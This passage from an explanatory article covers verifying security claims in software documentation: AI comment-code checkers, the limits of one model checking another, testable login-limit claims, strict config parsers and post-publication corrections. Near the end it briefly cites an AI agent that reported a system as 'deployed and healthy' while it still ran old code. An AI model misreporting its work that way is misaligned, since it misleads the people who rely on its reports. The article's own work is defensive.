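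DocPrism examines one function at a time, which is a serious weakness when checking safeguards. For example, it flagged a comment in pandas, a Python toolkit for data analysis, for promising more than the code does. The comment describes keeping a record of certain calculations, but the function only turns the recording on, and another function in the same file does the recording. A limit on login attempts may also be split between one function that counts failures and another that refuses the login, so a tool like this could report a working limit as missing. It could also approve both functions when nothing calls them.

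Results on artificial errors can greatly overstate a detector's accuracy. On a benchmark that paired old comments with newer code, 83% of the flags from C4RLLaMA, an earlier detector, were correct. It also flagged all 500 of DocPrism's real Java functions, but only about 8% of the flags in a sample were correct.

### Whether a model can check a model

In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) test documentation by trying to rebuild the code from it. A model reads a function's comment and the surrounding file, but not the function itself, and writes its own version. It then compares this version with the original and revises the comment if they differ.

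The researchers used functions that already had tests, so they could check the model's judgment by running the code. When the model judged the two versions equivalent, the tests confirmed this in only 66.4% of cases, though a later comparison in the paper gives 88.9%. The same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote the comments, rebuilt the code and judged the result, so a misunderstanding at one stage could easily carry over to the next.

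Using a different model as the checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, both will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same claims. The true figure for security documentation is unknown, but all five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same package names, which suggests that models from different companies share some errors. Running the software is a more independent check, because whether a login limit works doesn't depend on how plausible its description is.

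*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also involves the user in the check. It translates finished code into structured English by mostly fixed rules, so if the code has no login limit, the translation shouldn't mention one. A model then links the user's request to the translation, highlights likely mismatches and asks the user what they intended.

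After the user approves the text, a program called a bounded model checker searches, up to a set limit, for inputs that would violate the approved properties. Depending on the test and the model, the share of tasks the code solved rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5% with this method.

The researchers also examined 394 bugs in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. About 82% were visible in the English translation. Most of the others depended on details such as how a library function behaves, which a user without programming experience could not judge. The most common cause of the visible bugs was a request that left something unclear. The model checker can't make up for an unclear request, because it tests only properties that somebody has written down. A user who never thought to ask for a login limit might approve an accurate description of a program without one.

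### From a claim to evidence

Suppose a manual contains the sentence "Logins are limited to five attempts." Nobody can test this properly because it doesn't specify whose attempts count, over what period, or what happens after the fifth. A testable version would be "After five wrong passwords for one account within 15 minutes, the server refuses all logins to that account for 15 minutes." This would limit an attacker to about 480 guesses a day on each account.

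The writer then names the setting that controls the limit, such as `login_max_failures = 5`. If nobody can find a setting or the code behind the limit, the protection probably doesn't exist. But a real setting may do less than its name suggests. OpenSSH, widely used software for logging in to remote computers, has a setting called MaxAuthTries that limits attempts per connection, so an attacker can reconnect and continue unless another protection stops them.

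Next comes the parser, the part of the program that reads the configuration file. A strict parser stops the program when it finds a setting it doesn't know. In Python, the check can be this short:

```python
known = {"port", "login_max_failures", "login_window_minutes"}
unknown = set(config) - known
if unknown:
    raise SystemExit(f"Unknown settings: {sorted(unknown)}")
```

OpenSSH's server and the web server nginx will not start if their configuration contains a setting they don't recognise, whereas the Linux password rules described earlier silently ignored "check_userpass". A strict parser catches settings that are invented, misspelled or no longer supported. It misses a setting that the program recognises but never uses. It also needs to check values, since a limit of 0 could mean "no attempts" or "no limit".

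Strictness can stop the service from starting after an upgrade removes a setting that the configuration file still uses. OpenSSH and nginx both let an administrator avoid most of this disruption by checking the file before restarting.

The test itself needs some care. Six wrong passwords prove nothing, because the server should refuse a wrong password whether or not it has a limit. A better test uses the right password for the sixth attempt:

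1. Log in with the right password to confirm that the account works.
2. Enter five wrong passwords.
3. Enter the right password. The server should refuse it.
4. Wait 15 minutes and enter the right password again. The server should accept it.
5. Turn the limit off and repeat the first three steps. The server should now accept the sixth attempt.

The last step confirms that the test can detect a missing limit. The test detects a setting that has no effect, but only for the login page it uses. The company's mobile app may log in through another route that has no limit. If four servers each keep their own count, an attacker may get 20 attempts instead of five. An attacker who tries one common password on thousands of accounts may never reach the limit on any of them.

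Finally, the vendor records the result. The in-toto format has a standard form for test results, so the kind of signed statement that shows where a package came from can also hold evidence about a claim. It would include the fingerprint of the tested program, the configuration, the tests and the outcome. With a date added, the manual could read: "Version 4.2.1 refuses a sixth attempt. Last tested December 4, 2026."

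This shows when someone presents an old result as evidence about a new version, much as the agent did when it called a system "deployed and healthy" while it was running the old code. It doesn't stop a dishonest vendor from signing a result for a test that nobody ran. The live server may also have different settings from the tested one, so a deployer should repeat the test there with a spare account.

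Some safeguards are procedures that people carry out, and checking them requires other evidence. If the documentation says "we review employees' access every quarter", an auditor could ask for the dated list of accounts from the last review and a record of the changes that followed.

### Correcting errors after publication

A true claim can become false when the software changes, so each documented safeguard needs an owner, a person or team that is told when its test fails and corrects the page. It also needs an expiry date by which someone must repeat the test. If nobody does, the project can display a warning on the website or delay the next release until the test is repeated. GitHub similarly places a 48-hour limit on unused publishing permissions. No study seems to have measured whether owners and expiry dates reduce false claims in manuals.

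Vendors can automate much of the checking of package and domain names. A nightly program could extract every package and web domain from the documentation, look each one up and compare its current owner with the owner on record when the page went online. The lookup would have found the unregistered names in the 120 llms.txt files, and the ownership check would catch a name that a stranger had since claimed. Similarly, PyPI periodically checks for expired domains because someone who buys a maintainer's old domain could receive the maintainer's email and reset the account password.

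Registries can act quickly once somebody reports a malicious package. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. But instructions to install a package can remain in circulation after the registry removes it. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes a malicious npm package, unused-imports, that still had 233 downloads a week in February 2026, after npm had put it under a security hold. DZone suggests that AI tools were still recommending it or that projects still had it in their lockfiles. Some of the downloads may have come from scanners.

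Copies of the documentation need their own corrections. A maintainer can search GitHub for an exact command, such as "npx react-codeshift", and notify the owner of each repository that contains it. Searching is much less useful for finding reworded copies of a sentence about login limits. The correction should list the affected versions and quote the wrong command so that people who search for it find the warning.

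The vendor can also put the correction in the product. If an invented setting called "login_limit" has spread through tutorials, the next version's parser can detect it and stop with a message that gives the real setting. Everyone who copied the setting into their configuration will see the message when they upgrade, including people the vendor cannot contact. An auditor who only copied the claim about the setting into a report will not see it, so the vendor also has to write to the customers who may have relied on the claim.
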